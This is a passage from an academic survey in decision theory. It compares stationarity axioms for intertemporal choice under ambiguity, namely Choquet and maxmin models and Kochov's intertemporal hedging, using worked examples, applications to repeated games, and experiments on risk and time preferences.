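This is Wakker's pessimism independence with dates in place of lotteries. The inserted payment may hedge f but cannot hedge g.

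In the election example, the tax cut is comonotonic with the carbon subsidy. Solar was as good as carbon before the change, so it must be at least as good afterwards. The manager with weights of 0.4 satisfies this requirement because she then prefers solar, while the optimist with weights of 0.6 violates it by preferring carbon.

Unlike the other stationarity axioms, the new condition applies in only one direction. Suppose the carbon subsidy had been 10.5 instead of 10. The cautious manager would initially have preferred carbon, worth 4.2, to solar, worth 4. After the delay and the tax cut, carbon would be worth (7 + 0.9 × 10.5) × 0.4 = 6.58 and solar 7.8, so she would switch to solar. Pessimistic stationarity permits this switch because the value of a hedge can outweigh a small initial disadvantage.

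Given the other axioms (continuity, monotonicity and time separability), pessimistic stationarity holds exactly when the agent follows Choquet expected discounted utility with a convex capacity. The capacity must be convex by the same kind of argument that made the weights of disjoint events add up under strong stationarity, except that A and B can now be any two events. The argument inserts a payment of 0.9 on B before a bet on A and before the equally good sure payment v(A). The inserted payment is comonotonic with the sure payment, so pessimistic stationarity implies that the stream with the two bets is at least as good as the other stream.

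Bets on A and on B together are worth as much as bets on "A or B" and on "A and B", so dividing the values of both streams by 0.9 gives

v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B).

Conversely, suppose the capacity is convex, h is comonotonic with g, and V(f) is at least V(g). Leaving out the sure payments, which only add constants,

V(h + βf) ≥ V(h) + βV(f) ≥ V(h) + βV(g) = V(h + βg).

The first inequality holds because, under a convex capacity, a combination is worth at least as much as its parts. The last equality holds because h and g are comonotonic.

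The proof of convexity compares bets only with sure payments, so an experimenter could look for violations using only such pairs. Wakker makes a similar observation about the one-period axioms. Bastianello and Faro do not extend his optimism independence to dates. If they did, the proof above would give the opposite inequality, which describes someone who likes leverage.

Bastianello and Faro slightly overstate what the theorem implies for their example. They write that a convex capacity makes v(A) + v(not A) strictly less than 1, and that a pessimistic manager will therefore strictly prefer solar. But convexity only makes the sum at most 1. An ordinary probability is a convex capacity, so the manager with weights of one half satisfies pessimistic stationarity and is still indifferent. The axiom therefore implies only a weak preference for solar.

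Even an agent with a non-additive convex capacity can be neutral about particular events. In the three-colour urn, the weights of 1/3 on red and 2/3 on "black or yellow" add up to 1 because the agent knows how many balls are red.

### Repeating a bet or switching

Kochov (2015), in *Time and No Lotteries*, used an axiom that mentions neither delay nor comonotonicity. Intertemporal hedging requires that, for any uncertain payments g and h and any sure payments before and after them,

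if (d, g, g, e) is as good as (d, h, h, e), then (d, g, h, e) is at least as good as (d, h, h, e).

Let g pay 10 if A occurs and h pay 10 if it does not, as in the streams compared earlier, but with values measured from the date of the first bet. With weights of 0.4 and β = 0.9, making the same bet twice gives 19 or nothing and is worth 7.6, while betting on A and then on not A gives 10 or 9 and is worth 9.4. The optimist with weights of 0.6 prefers to repeat the bet, which violates the axiom.

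Kochov describes the axiom as requiring that the agent benefit more from smoothing consumption across states than across time. Someone who repeats a bet gets the same payment at both dates in every state, but her total depends heavily on the state. If she switches bets instead, she gets a high payment at one date and a low payment at the other, but her total is nearly the same in every state.

This comparison isolates the value of the hedge only if the two repeated bets are equally good. If h paid only 1 on not A, hedging with it would give the agent 10 if A occurs and 0.9 otherwise. That is worth 0.9 + 9.1 × 0.4 = 4.54, far less than the 7.6 from betting on A twice, even though h pays off when the bet on A does not.

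The bets need not have the same prize or weight. In the three-colour urn, the agent gives black a weight of 1/6 and "red or yellow" a weight of 1/2. A bet of 30 on black and a bet of 10 on "red or yellow" are each worth 5, and repeating either is worth 9.5. Black followed by "red or yellow" gives 30 if the ball is black and 9 otherwise, which is worth 9 + 21 × 1/6 = 12.5. For a bet of 20 on red and a bet of 10 on "black or yellow", switching is worth the same as repeating either bet, about 12.67. The agent values a hedge against the unknown split between black and yellow, but not against the known chance of red.

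Intertemporal hedging is Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion with a particular mixture. If h pays X and g pays Y, repeating each gives totals of (1 + β)X and (1 + β)Y, while g followed by h gives Y + βX. This total is an average of the other two, weighted 1/(1 + β) on the repeated Y and β/(1 + β) on the repeated X. With β = 0.9, the weights are about 0.53 and 0.47. So the axiom requires that when the two repeated totals are equally good, this average is at least as good as either.

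If an agent satisfies comonotonic stationarity, that one average is enough to make her capacity convex. Suppose X and Y have the same value. Repeating X is then worth (1 + β)V(X), which equals V(Y) + βV(X), so by the axiom

V(Y + βX) ≥ V(Y) + βV(X).

If X and Y differ in value, we can add a constant to one of them to make the values equal. The constant raises both sides of the inequality by the same amount, so the inequality also holds for the original pair, and therefore for every pair. Replacing X by X/β then gives V(X + Y) ≥ V(X) + V(Y). As an earlier section showed, this holds for all pairs only if the capacity is convex. Given the other axioms, comonotonic stationarity and intertemporal hedging together are therefore equivalent to pessimistic stationarity.

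An agent whose discount factor depends on how much she consumes may also prefer to switch bets, for reasons unrelated to unknown probabilities. Time separability rules out this kind of discounting here.

If the axiom required indifference between switching and repeating, the same argument would turn the inequality into an equality and lead to discounted expected utility. Bastianello and Faro credit Kochov with this observation but prefer to start from strong stationarity. In their view, starting from indifference resembles deriving expected utility from Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin theory without knowing the independence axiom.

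### Inserting only sure payments

Kochov combined intertemporal hedging with a weaker form of stationarity. Path stationarity, as Bastianello and Faro state it, requires that, for any sure payment x,

(d, f, e) is at least as good as (d, g, e′) if and only if (x, d, f, e) is at least as good as (x, d, g, e′).

The agent gets x at date 0 and everything else one date later. A sure payment depends on no event, so it can always come at date 0, and the axiom doesn't have to be stated separately for each date. Kochov's original version let every later payment be uncertain, but Bastianello and Faro note that one uncertain payment in each stream is enough for his result.

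Gilboa and Schmeidler justified the corresponding restriction in the one-period theory by arguing that people can picture the mixture of an act with a constant more easily than its mixture with an arbitrary act, and so are less likely to reverse a preference. The same reasoning applies across dates. People can take a guaranteed payment of 7 next year into account more easily than one that depends on the same election as the subsidies.

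Kochov proved that continuity, monotonicity, time separability, path stationarity and intertemporal hedging hold exactly when there are a closed, convex set C of probabilities, a continuous utility u and a discount factor β between 0 and 1 such that the agent ranks acts by

V(h) = min over P in C of E_P[Σ β^t u(h_t)].

The agent calculates total discounted utility in each state and takes its lowest expectation over the priors in C. Her preferences determine C uniquely. When C is the core of a convex capacity, this lowest expectation is Choquet expected discounted utility.

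As in the proof for comonotonic stationarity, let I(X) be the value of a payoff X made up of discounted totals. Path stationarity gives I(βX) = βI(X) and I(X + c) = I(X) + c for any constant c, but it does not provide comonotonic additivity. Intertemporal hedging has to do more of the work:

1. If two payoffs are equally good, their average with weights 1/(1 + β) and β/(1 + β) is at least as good as either. Adding constants extends this to payoffs with different values: the average is worth at least the same average of their values.
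2. Averaging the averages again and again gives weights as close as we like to any others. I is continuous, so the inequality holds for every pair of weights, which makes I concave.
3. Since I(0) = 0, concavity implies that I(λX)/λ never rises as λ grows. But it has the same value at λ = 1, β, β² and so on, and also at 1/β, 1/β² and so on. It must therefore be constant, so doubling or halving a payoff doubles or halves its value.

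The probabilities then come from Gilboa and Schmeidler's argument for the one-period theory. For each payoff X, there is a probability under which X has an expectation of I(X) and every other payoff Y has an expectation of at least I(Y). The set C consists of these probabilities, their averages, and any limits needed to close it.

Path stationarity is compatible with other attitudes if we drop intertemporal hedging. Kochov argues in *Stationary Cardinal Utility* that stationarity for sure insertions leaves only criteria with a constant attitude to ambiguity, meaning that the agent's caution does not change when she becomes richer by the same amount in every state or when all payoffs double. Few criteria have this property. Besides maxmin, Kochov names the Choquet expectation and the Hurwicz criterion, which takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expectations.

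### From strong stationarity to Koopmans

The stationarity axioms are strong, pessimistic, comonotonic, path and Koopmans' stationarity, and each implies the next. The table shows what each axiom lets an observer insert before f and g, and which model results when we add continuity, monotonicity and time separability.

| Axiom | Inserted payment | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong stationarity | any | discounted expected utility |
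| Pessimistic stationarity | comonotonic with g | Choquet expected discounted utility, convex capacity |
| Comonotonic stationarity | comonotonic with f and g | Choquet expected discounted utility, any capacity |
| Comonotonic stationarity and intertemporal hedging | comonotonic with f and g | Choquet expected discounted utility, convex capacity |
| Path stationarity and intertemporal hedging | sure | maxmin over discounted totals |
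| Koopmans' stationarity | sure, with f and g also sure | discounted utility, for sure streams only |

None of these implications holds in reverse. The agent with weights of 0.4 satisfies pessimistic but not strong stationarity, and the optimist with weights of 0.6 satisfies comonotonic but not pessimistic stationarity.

For the last link, consider again someone who values a stream by the expected square root of its discounted total. She satisfies Koopmans' axiom, because taking a square root does not change the ranking of sure streams. At date 1, she is indifferent between a sure 2.5 and a bet that pays 10 with a known probability of one half. If she also receives a sure 10 at date 0 and the other payments move to date 2, her discounted total is 18.1 or 10 with the bet and about 12.0 with the sure payment. The expected square root is 3.71 for the bet and 3.47 for the sure payment, so she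 now prefers the bet. Being richer has made her less cautious, which path stationarity rules out.

The remaining link, between comonotonic and path stationarity, separates the Choquet model from the maxmin model. Neither model contains the other. The optimist has no maxmin representation because she violates intertemporal hedging, and some maxmin agents have no Choquet representation.

### When comonotonic payments hedge each other

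Suppose a firm drills wells and gets paid when there is a drought. Rain is normal in state 1, and there is a mild drought in state 2 and a severe drought in state 3. Contract X pays 1 in any drought, so X = (0, 1, 1), and contract Y pays 1 only in a severe drought, so Y = (0, 0, 1). The payoffs are comonotonic because a worse drought never reduces either payment.

The firm's manager consults two forecasters. One expects either normal rain or a severe drought, with probabilities (0.5, 0, 0.5). The other thinks a drought is more likely but would probably be mild, with probabilities (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The manager's set C contains these two forecasts and all their averages. To find the lowest expectation, she only needs to check the two forecasts, because an average never gives a lower expectation than both of them.

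| Payoff | Under (0.5, 0, 0.5) | Under (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Y = (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| X + Y = (0, 1, 2) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The contracts are worth 0.5 and 0.2 separately but 0.9 together. The first forecast is worst for X because it gives the lowest chance of any drought, and the second is worst for Y because it gives the lowest chance of a severe one. When the manager holds both contracts, she has to value them under the same forecast, and neither forecast is worst for both.

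This violates comonotonic stationarity. The manager is indifferent between X and a sure payment of 0.5 at the same date. Delaying both by one date and inserting Y before them breaks this indifference, even though Y is comonotonic with both. With β = 0.9, the stream with X has a total of (0, 0.9, 1.9). Its expectations are 0.95 and 0.83, and its value is the lower one, 0.83. The stream with the sure payment is worth 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65. Path stationarity still holds, because inserting a sure payment adds the same amount to the value of both streams.

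The manager even gains by switching between comonotonic bets. If the payment for a severe drought rises from 1 to 2.5, that contract is worth 0.5, the same as X. Repeating either contract is worth 0.95. Taking the severe-drought contract first and then X gives (0, 0.9, 3.4), which has a lowest expectation of 1.13. A Choquet agent who valued the two contracts equally would be indifferent among the three plans.

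Such a gain is impossible if C is the core of a convex capacity, because one probability in the core then gives both of two comonotonic payoffs their lowest expectation. Here the capacity that gives each event its lowest probability under the two forecasts has v(state 3) = 0.2 and v(state 2 or 3) = 0.5. It is convex, and its core contains the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but the manager's set does not. These probabilities combine the lower chance of any drought with the lower chance of a severe one, and they give X an expectation of 0.5, Y an expectation of 0.2, and X + Y an expectation of 0.7.

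A maxmin agent satisfies comonotonic stationarity only if her set of priors C is the core of a convex capacity. The axiom implies that she values every act by its Choquet expectation with respect to some capacity. Because she likes hedges, this capacity is convex, so her value for each act is its minimum expectation over the capacity's core. Her preferences determine C uniquely, so C must be that core.

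For other sets of probabilities, hedging can help with all but very few pairs of payoffs. *Linearity with Multiple Priors* (1996) shows that, for sets of probabilities in general, the lowest expectation of a sum of two payoffs equals the sum of their lowest expectations exactly when one payoff is constant or is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Two copies of X qualify, and so do X and 3X + 2, but X and Y do not. Klibanoff (2001), in *Characterizing uncertainty aversion through preference for mixtures*, proposes characterising theories of uncertainty aversion by the pairs of acts for which they permit a strict preference for a mixture. By that standard, maxmin is much more permissive than the Choquet model with a convex capacity, which permits such a preference only if the acts are not comonotonic.

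With only two states, the maxmin and cautious Choquet models coincide. Any two non-constant payoffs that move in the same direction are then positive multiples of each other plus a constant, and any closed, convex set of probabilities is the core of a convex capacity. An experimenter who uses only bets on one event and its complement therefore cannot tell the two models apart. Distinguishing them requires at least three states and nested bets, such as the two drought contracts.

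Comonotonic stationarity can therefore fail even for someone whose caution comes entirely from not knowing the probabilities. Whether it should fail depends on how she interprets the forecasts. If she treats them only as lower bounds on the probability of each event, she has no reason to exclude (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and X and Y should not hedge each other. But if she thinks one of the forecasters is right and does not know which, preparing for both forecasters' worst cases at once would be excessive, and she has good reason to value the contracts more highly together than separately.

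## Other reasons to prefer payments that move in opposite directions

Someone who bets on red this year and black next year may be hedging because the composition of the urn is unknown. But some people would also switch sides when betting on a fair coin. In Kochov's theorem, intertemporal hedging reveals uncertainty aversion only because the other axioms exclude agents who have other reasons to switch.

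### Disliking variable totals when the odds are known

Suppose A is the event that a fair coin lands heads. With β = 0.9, a bet of 10 on heads at both dates gives a discounted total of 19 or 0, while a bet on heads followed by a bet on tails gives 10 or 9. The expected total is 9.5 either way. But the agent from earlier sections who values a stream by the expected square root of its total gets 2.18 from repeating the bet and 3.08 from switching, so she prefers the hedge even though she knows the odds exactly.

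This is correlation aversion, a dislike of streams whose payments at different dates tend to be good together and bad together. Kochov credits similar conditions to Richard (1975), who called the attitude multivariate risk aversion, and to Epstein and Tanny (1980), who called it correlation aversion. Both papers use known probabilities.

The square root is one example of a function φ that the agent applies to lifetime utility before taking an expectation. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, shows which functions produce hedging in a wider class of models, named after David Kreps and Evan Porteus. A Kreps–Porteus agent who consumes c now and faces a lottery over what follows assigns this prospect the value

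V = u(c) + β φ⁻¹(E[φ(V′)]),

where V′ is the value of what follows. The function u describes how she trades off consumption between dates, and φ describes her attitude to risk. She shows intertemporal hedging exactly when φ is concave, meaning that she is risk averse about future utility.

Suppose a single coin toss decides whether she gets utility x or y at each of two dates. If she gets the same utility at both dates, her total is (1 + β)x or (1 + β)y. If she gets one at the first date and the other at the second, her total is x + βy or y + βx. The two pairs of totals have the same average, but the second pair is closer together, so she prefers it if φ is concave. Conversely, suppose she always prefers the closer pair. Repeating the comparison, starting each time from the closer pair, brings the totals as near to their average as we like. So she likes the average at least as much as an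 even chance of the two original totals, which makes a continuous φ concave.

(Stanca reserves the term "correlation aversion" for preferring a fresh toss at each date to one toss that settles both. That is a different comparison, because the fresh toss also delays some of the news.)

An observer can detect this motive using bets with known odds. Path stationarity also rules it out when the discount factor is constant, because under expected utility only a linear φ gives the constant caution that the axiom requires.

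### Impatience that depends on consumption

Another possible cause survives path stationarity. Suppose an agent values consumption at two dates by

u(c₁) + b(c₁)u(c₂),

so that the discount factor b depends on how much she consumes first. Let u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. The stream (1, 0) is then worth 1, (0, 1) is worth b(0), (1, 1) is worth 1 + b(1), and (0, 0) is worth nothing. Equal chances of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an expected value of [1 + b(0)]/2, and equal chances of (1, 1) and (0, 0) have an expected value of [1 + b(1)]/2. She prefers the payments that offset each other exactly when b(0) is greater than b(1).

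With b(0) = 0.9 and b(1) = 0.7, the values are 0.95 and 0.85. She is more patient when she receives nothing at the first date, which makes a payment at the second date worth more to her, so she wants the second payment to come when the first does not. She has ordinary probabilities and no separate function φ.

For longer streams, the value is u(c₀) + b(c₀)u(c₁) + b(c₀)b(c₁)u(c₂) and so on. Hirofumi Uzawa introduced a special case in 1968, and Epstein extended it to uncertain consumption in 1983. The model satisfies path stationarity because inserting a sure x at the start of a stream multiplies the expected value of what follows by b(x) and adds u(x), which can't reverse a ranking. Kochov shows that stationarity, continuity and a mild condition on tastes imply this form of discounting, even without assuming expected utility or time separability.

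*Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility* (Kochov and Song, 2023) reviews an old dispute over whether people become less patient as they consume more. Irving Fisher argued in 1930 that present needs may press harder on the poor, which would make the rich more patient. Milton Friedman preferred the opposite assumption because he thought Fisher's led to "disequilibrium behavior". Many applied economists also assume that impatience rises with consumption, but Kochov notes that they do so for convenience, to get a unique and stable steady state. If Fisher was right, the rise in patience with consumption makes people prefer to repeat a bet, and an observer who ignores this effect will underestimate their uncertainty aversion.

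### When the payment comes and how much it is

Kochov proposes separating uncertainty aversion from this kind of discounting by looking at uncertainty about when someone receives a fixed amount, rather than how much she receives. His example is a person who expects a tax refund but doesn't know when it will arrive.

Suppose an agent with the discount factors above will receive 1 at one of every two dates, for ever. Under the first plan, the payments are 1, 0, 1, 0, … if A occurs and 0, 1, 0, 1, … if it does not. The second plan swaps the two patterns. She can also follow the first plan for two dates and the second from then on, so that an unfavourable order at the start is followed by a favourable one.

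| Plan | Value if A | Value if not A | A has a known probability of 1/2 | A and not A have weights of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.70 | 2.43 | 2.57 | 2.54 |
| Second | 2.43 | 2.70 | 2.57 | 2.54 |
| First, then second | 2.53 | 2.60 | 2.57 | 2.56 |

If she knows the odds, she gains nothing by changing plans. Every pair of dates contains one payment of 1 and one of 0, so either order multiplies the value of everything later by 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Her changing impatience therefore gives her no reason to make the order in a later pair depend on the order in an earlier one. With weights of 0.4 she does gain, because changing plans narrows the gap between the two states.

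Kochov turns this into a new hedging axiom. The axiom concerns an act that puts a fixed list of outcomes in an order that depends on the state and repeats that order forever. If this act is at least as good as another act g, which need not have this form, then following it for one round before starting g must be at least as good as starting g immediately. Kochov proves that an agent with stationary preferences satisfies the axiom exactly when she follows maxmin expected utility, with a discount factor that may depend on consumption.

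This interpretation requires stationarity. Someone who applies a concave φ to her total would also prefer to change plans, even when the odds are known, because doing so brings the two totals closer together. Comparing plans distinguishes uncertainty aversion from changing impatience but not from a dislike of variable totals, so an experimenter would also need to test stationarity.

Kochov concedes that pure uncertainty about timing may be hard to find outside the laboratory, since most uncertainty affects both the date and the amount of a payment. An advantage of the test is that it doesn't require events with known probabilities or measuring the sure payment that a person considers as good as each bet.

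In *Ambiguity and endogenous discounting*, a later version of the analysis, Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2019) identify a form of correlation over time that ambiguity-averse agents dislike but that consumption-dependent discounting alone gives no reason to dislike. They also derive this kind of discounting from axioms without assuming that the agent's beliefs are ordinary probabilities.

### Non-additive weights on dates

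A person can want payments to offset each other even when nothing is uncertain. Someone who earns most of her income in summer may prefer a second job in winter to one in summer at the same pay. *Expectation and Variation in Multi-Period Decisions* (Gilboa, 1989) models such preferences by applying Schmeidler's theory to dates instead of states.

Let H be a high payoff and L a low one, and suppose someone regards four dates as equally important but dislikes change. Gilboa considers these preferences plausible for her:

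(H, H, L, L) is as good as (L, L, H, H), and both are better than (H, L, H, L) and (L, H, L, H).

No fixed weights on the dates fit this ranking. Preferring (H, H, L, L) to (L, H, L, H) requires more weight on date 1 than on date 4, but preferring (L, L, H, H) to (H, L, H, L) requires the reverse. The contradiction has the same form as the one in Ellsberg's three-colour problem.

Two streams are comonotonic in this setting if there is no pair of dates at which the first stream is higher on one date and the second is higher on the other. Mixing comonotonic streams cannot smooth out their highs and lows, so Gilboa requires independence only for them. He adds an axiom for streams that have the same payments over some interval and also just before and just after it. Replacing the payments inside the interval by others, in the same way for both streams, must leave their ranking unchanged. With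 the usual technical conditions, the value of a stream is then

V(f) = Σ [pᵢu(fᵢ) + δᵢ|u(fᵢ) − u(fᵢ₋₁)|],

where pᵢ is the weight of date i and δᵢ is the bonus or penalty for a change since the previous date. There is no such term at the first date, so δ₁ = 0, and pᵢ must be at least |δᵢ| + |δᵢ₊₁| so that a higher payment never makes a stream worse. If every δᵢ after the first is negative, the agent is averse to variation.

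With four dates, let each pᵢ be 1/4, let each δᵢ after the first be −0.1, and let H and L be worth 10 and 0. The stream (10, 10, 0, 0) changes once and is worth 5 − 1 = 4, while (10, 0, 10, 0) changes three times and is worth 5 − 3 = 2. The opposite stream, (0, 10, 0, 10), is also worth 2. Together, these two alternating streams pay 10 at every date and are worth 10, which is 6 more than the sum of their separate values. In Bastianello and Faro's model, they would not hedge each other, because both are sure.

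The same dislike of variation discourages hedging bets between dates. Suppose there are two dates with weights of one half and a penalty of 0.1, and the agent values the stream in each state by Gilboa's formula before taking an ordinary expectation. Repeating a bet of 10 on a fair coin gives her (10, 10) or (0, 0), with an expected value of 5. Switching sides at the second date gives her (10, 0) or (0, 10), each worth 4 after the penalty. Only someone who likes variation would have a reason to switch here, so dislike of variation cannot explain the behaviour that Kochov's axiom describes, though it can hide uncertainty aversion.

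Weights on dates also conflict with stationarity. With three equally weighted dates and the same penalty of 0.1, the agent prefers (10, 10, 0) to (10, 0, 10) but (0, 0, 10) to (0, 10, 0), so today's payment reverses her ranking of the later payments. Mononen (2024) proves in *Dynamically Consistent Intertemporal Dual-Self Expected Utility* that if the ranking of later payments must not depend on earlier ones, Choquet weights on dates reduce to ordinary discounted utility. That independence means the discount factor could change only when today's payment crosses the overall value of the future, while Choquet weights let it change only when the order of the dates by payment size changes. Today's payment can cross the value of the future without changing places with any single later payment, so the discount factor cannot change there.

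### Saving and borrowing

In all the models so far, the agent consumes each payment when it arrives. Kochov's example of hedging assumes that the person cannot save and has no other source of consumption. Gilboa has to assume limits on his firm's storage, since otherwise the firm could smooth its own output. Stanca specifies that the risk concerns consumption rather than income.

If people can save and borrow freely at one interest rate, the timing of their income matters only because it affects the income's present value. This can make someone with ordinary discounted expected utility prefer to switch bets. Suppose the payments are now in money, and a payment of 1 next year has a present value of 0.9. She gets utility √c from consuming c at a date, and her discount factor is 0.9. A fair coin toss at the first date settles her bets at both dates.

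Without saving or borrowing, repeating a bet of 10 gives her a value of 1.9 × √10 or nothing, and switching gives her √10 or 0.9 × √10. Both have an expected value of about 3.00. With saving and borrowing, she spreads the present value of her income evenly over the two dates. If she repeats the bet, she still consumes either 10 at both dates or nothing at either, so the expected value stays at about 3.00. If she switches, she is paid at only one date, but she can now move some of that income to the other. Its present value is 10 or 9, so she can consume about 5.26 or 4.74 at both dates, which raises the expected value to about 4.25.

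Mathematically, this is correlation aversion, since her utility is concave in a discounted total, but it comes from the credit market rather than from her attitude to lifetime utility. The credit market also weakens Kochov's distinction between when a payment arrives and how large it is, because for someone who can borrow, a refund that comes a year late is the same as a slightly smaller refund today.

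For small bets the effect nearly disappears. A person with substantial savings hardly cares whether a coin toss with known odds changes the present value of her payments by a few dollars. But if she gives each colour in an urn with unknown odds a weight of 0.4, repeating a bet of 10 is still worth 7.6 to her, and switching colours is worth 9.4. These figures are already based on present values, so access to credit does not change the value of hedging against unknown odds.

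The best control is to offer people the same two plans twice, once with a fair coin and once with an urn of unknown composition. Concave lifetime utility, changing impatience and access to credit all affect choices even with the coin, where the odds are known. So if someone pays no more to switch bets on the urn than on the coin, her switching is no evidence of uncertainty aversion.

### Correlation in repeated games

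Attitudes to correlation also affect which agreements people can keep. Gilboa observed that two identical players in a repeated zero-sum game may both gain from changing the order in which they win. When one player's payoff changes from one period to the next, the other's changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so if both dislike variation, both benefit from fewer changes.

Kochov and Song study such gains when the players know the probabilities of all random events. One of their examples is the repeated prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose mutual cooperation for ever is worth 2 to each player, mutual defection for ever is worth 0, and if one player always defects while the other always cooperates, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator −1.

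The players can toss a coin once and follow the result forever, or toss it again each round. With ordinary discounted utility, the two methods are equally good. Players averse to correlation prefer fresh tosses, because a bad result lasts only one round. Kochov and Song prove that if impatience rises with utility and no single outcome is best for everyone, some plans with fresh tosses give the players more than any single toss could.

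Taking turns can be even better. Suppose exploiting the other player gives 2 in that round and a discount factor of 0.5, being exploited gives −0.1 and a factor of 0.9, and mutual cooperation gives 0.6 and a factor of 0.7. These numbers produce the values of 4, −1 and 2 above. If the players alternate, the one exploited first gets a value v that satisfies

v = −0.1 + 0.9 × (2 + 0.5v),

which gives v ≈ 3.09. The other player gets about 3.55. Both prefer this to the 2 they would get from constant cooperation, because each player is most patient just before her turn to win. Neither would gain by breaking the agreement if the punishment were mutual defection for ever.

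If the players prefer positive correlation, agreements become much harder to keep. Suppose a single coin toss decides between mutual cooperation for ever and an arrangement in which player 1 always cooperates while player 2 always defects. Before the toss, the agreement is worth 0.5 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. Player 1 has reason to agree, because always defecting guarantees her only 0. But if she loses the toss, keeping the agreement gives her −1 for ever. No punishment can push her below 0, so she will defect however patient she is.

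Fresh tosses would solve this problem for players with ordinary discounted utility, since player 1's expected future payoff would always be 0.5. But fresh tosses are inefficient for players who like correlation, who can reach this efficient payoff only with a single toss. Kochov and Song prove that, however patient such players are, constant mutual cooperation is the only efficient outcome they can sustain without either ever having a reason to deviate. The usual "folk theorems" for repeated games, by contrast, imply that sufficiently patient players can sustain many efficient outcomes.

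Efficient agreements can also break down when the preference for correlation comes from patience that rises with utility (Fisher's case). A player who is doing well becomes more patient, so it is efficient to give her more later and her opponent more now, which makes her more patient still. In symmetric games with two players, every efficient path without randomisation eventually gives one player her best outcome for ever, unless both get the same utility at every date. If the loser ends up below what she can guarantee herself, she will abandon the agreement. In some games other than the prisoners' dilemma, patient players can still keep part of the gain from trading utility across dates by stopping before the loser falls that far.

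Kochov and Song separate the two effects with a model due to Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, in which the discount factor is constant and players may care more about smooth consumption than about risk. These players also like correlation, and in the prisoners' dilemma mutual cooperation is again the only efficient outcome they can sustain. In other games, they can sustain unequal efficient outcomes. If a single coin toss chooses between two outcomes that both give each player more than she can guarantee herself, the loser still has a reason to keep the agreement.

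## Experiments on hedging between dates

The best-known evidence that people hedge between dates comes from Andreoni and Sprenger's *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* (2012), though they designed their experiment to test whether people seem impatient partly because future payments are risky. They asked 80 students at the University of California, San Diego, to divide 100 tokens between a payment in one week and another four or eight weeks after that. A token was worth 20 cents at the later date and between 14 and 20 cents at the earlier one. Each student made 84 of these decisions and received the payments from one of them, plus $5 at each date.

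In one condition, both payments were certain. In another, each payment had a 50% chance of arriving, determined by a separate roll of a die. Discounted expected utility predicts the same division of money between the two dates in both conditions, because halving both probabilities halves the value of every division.

The students behaved quite differently. They put every token on one date in 81% of their divisions when payments were certain, but in only 26% when payments were risky. The two conditions shared 14 divisions, and 85% of the students changed at least one of them. The average change was 27% of the budget. Andreoni and Sprenger saw this as evidence of a direct preference for certainty, with one utility function for sure payments and another for risky ones.

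### One draw or two

A simpler explanation is that splitting money between dates diversifies risk when a separate draw decides each date's payment. Suppose a student has $20 to place, and waiting earns nothing extra. If she puts it all on one date, she gets $20 or nothing with equal chances. If she puts $10 on each of two dates, she gets $10 half of the time, $20 a quarter of the time and nothing a quarter of the time.

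If one draw determines both payments, splitting the money between dates does not reduce a participant's risk, since her total is $20 or zero however she divides it. The payments are comonotonic because both arrive or neither does. If each date has a separate draw, the payments are uncorrelated and not comonotonic, since in one state only the first arrives and in another only the second.

A Choquet agent who gives an event of probability p a weight of p², and who does not discount, values a 50% chance of $20 on one date at 20 × 0.25 = $5. Suppose the $20 is instead split equally between two dates. If each date has its own draw, she receives at least $10 in total with probability 0.75 and $20 with probability 0.25, so the split is worth 10 × 0.5625 + 10 × 0.0625 = $6.25. If a single draw decides both payments, she receives either $20 or nothing, so the split is worth $5, the same as the bet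 on one date.

In *On the Elicitation of Time Preference under Conditions of Risk* (2013, published as a comment in 2015), Cheung repeated the experiment with 63 Australian students and added a condition with a single draw. The students earned 24 Australian dollars on average. The table gives the average number of tokens they put on the earlier date when the later one was five weeks away.

| Gain from waiting | Both certain | Separate draws | One draw |
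|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.0 | 60.8 | 74.3 |
| 18% | 19.9 | 41.4 | 29.2 |
| 43% | 8.6 | 29.8 | 15.6 |

Across all decisions, a student's division differed from their division under certainty by an average of 29.65 tokens with separate draws and 14.75 tokens with one draw. So about half of the original effect remains when diversification is impossible. Students put everything on one date in 72% of decisions under certainty, 17% with separate draws and 51% with one draw.

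Hedging cannot explain the remaining half. Under Choquet expected discounted utility, one draw multiplies the value of every division by the same weight, so the best division is the same as under certainty. An agent who dislikes variable totals should not change her division either. Cheung reports a referee's suggestion that some students wrongly believed splitting would still help them. Inconsistency probably contributes too, because a student who already puts everything on one date can only err towards the middle. If risk makes the task harder, more errors will look like more balanced choices. When the later payment was ten weeks away, the difference between one draw and certainty was not statistically significant.

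In a second experiment, Cheung had 81 other students choose between an earlier and a later payment, without the option of splitting money between them. Their choices implied an annual discount rate of 39.1% when the payments were certain and 38.8% when each had a 50% chance of arriving. A general preference for certainty might not show up here, because the two options were either both certain or both risky. But if the students had separate utility functions for certain and risky payments, the two rates should have differed.

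### Do people look at dates or totals?

Two more comments appeared in 2015, both with the same title as the original article. Andreoni and Sprenger had ruled out explanations based on probability weighting because they applied the weights at each date separately, so the weight on a 50% chance multiplies both payments and cancels out. Epper and Fehr-Duda (2015) pointed out that weighting does produce diversification if people care about the risk of the whole portfolio. The two approaches differ in whether they take expectations first or add up over dates first, and the agent in the example above adds up first. The size of the effect depends on the weighting function. With the one that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1992, which overweights small probabilities, the split would be worth about 8.6 and the single payment 8.4.

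Miao and Zhong (2015) concluded from their own experiment that people's attitude to risk differs from their willingness to shift consumption between dates, with no need for a special preference for certainty. Andreoni and Sprenger had dismissed most models of this kind because they reduce to expected utility when all uncertainty resolves at once, as it did in their laboratory. But expected utility over whole streams need not be discounted expected utility. An agent who maximises the expected square root of her total payment has an expected utility of 2.24 if she puts $20 on one date and 2.70 if she splits it, even if both draws take place immediately. In their reply, Andreoni and Sprenger (2015) maintained that attitudes to risk cannot take the place of a desire for smooth payments.

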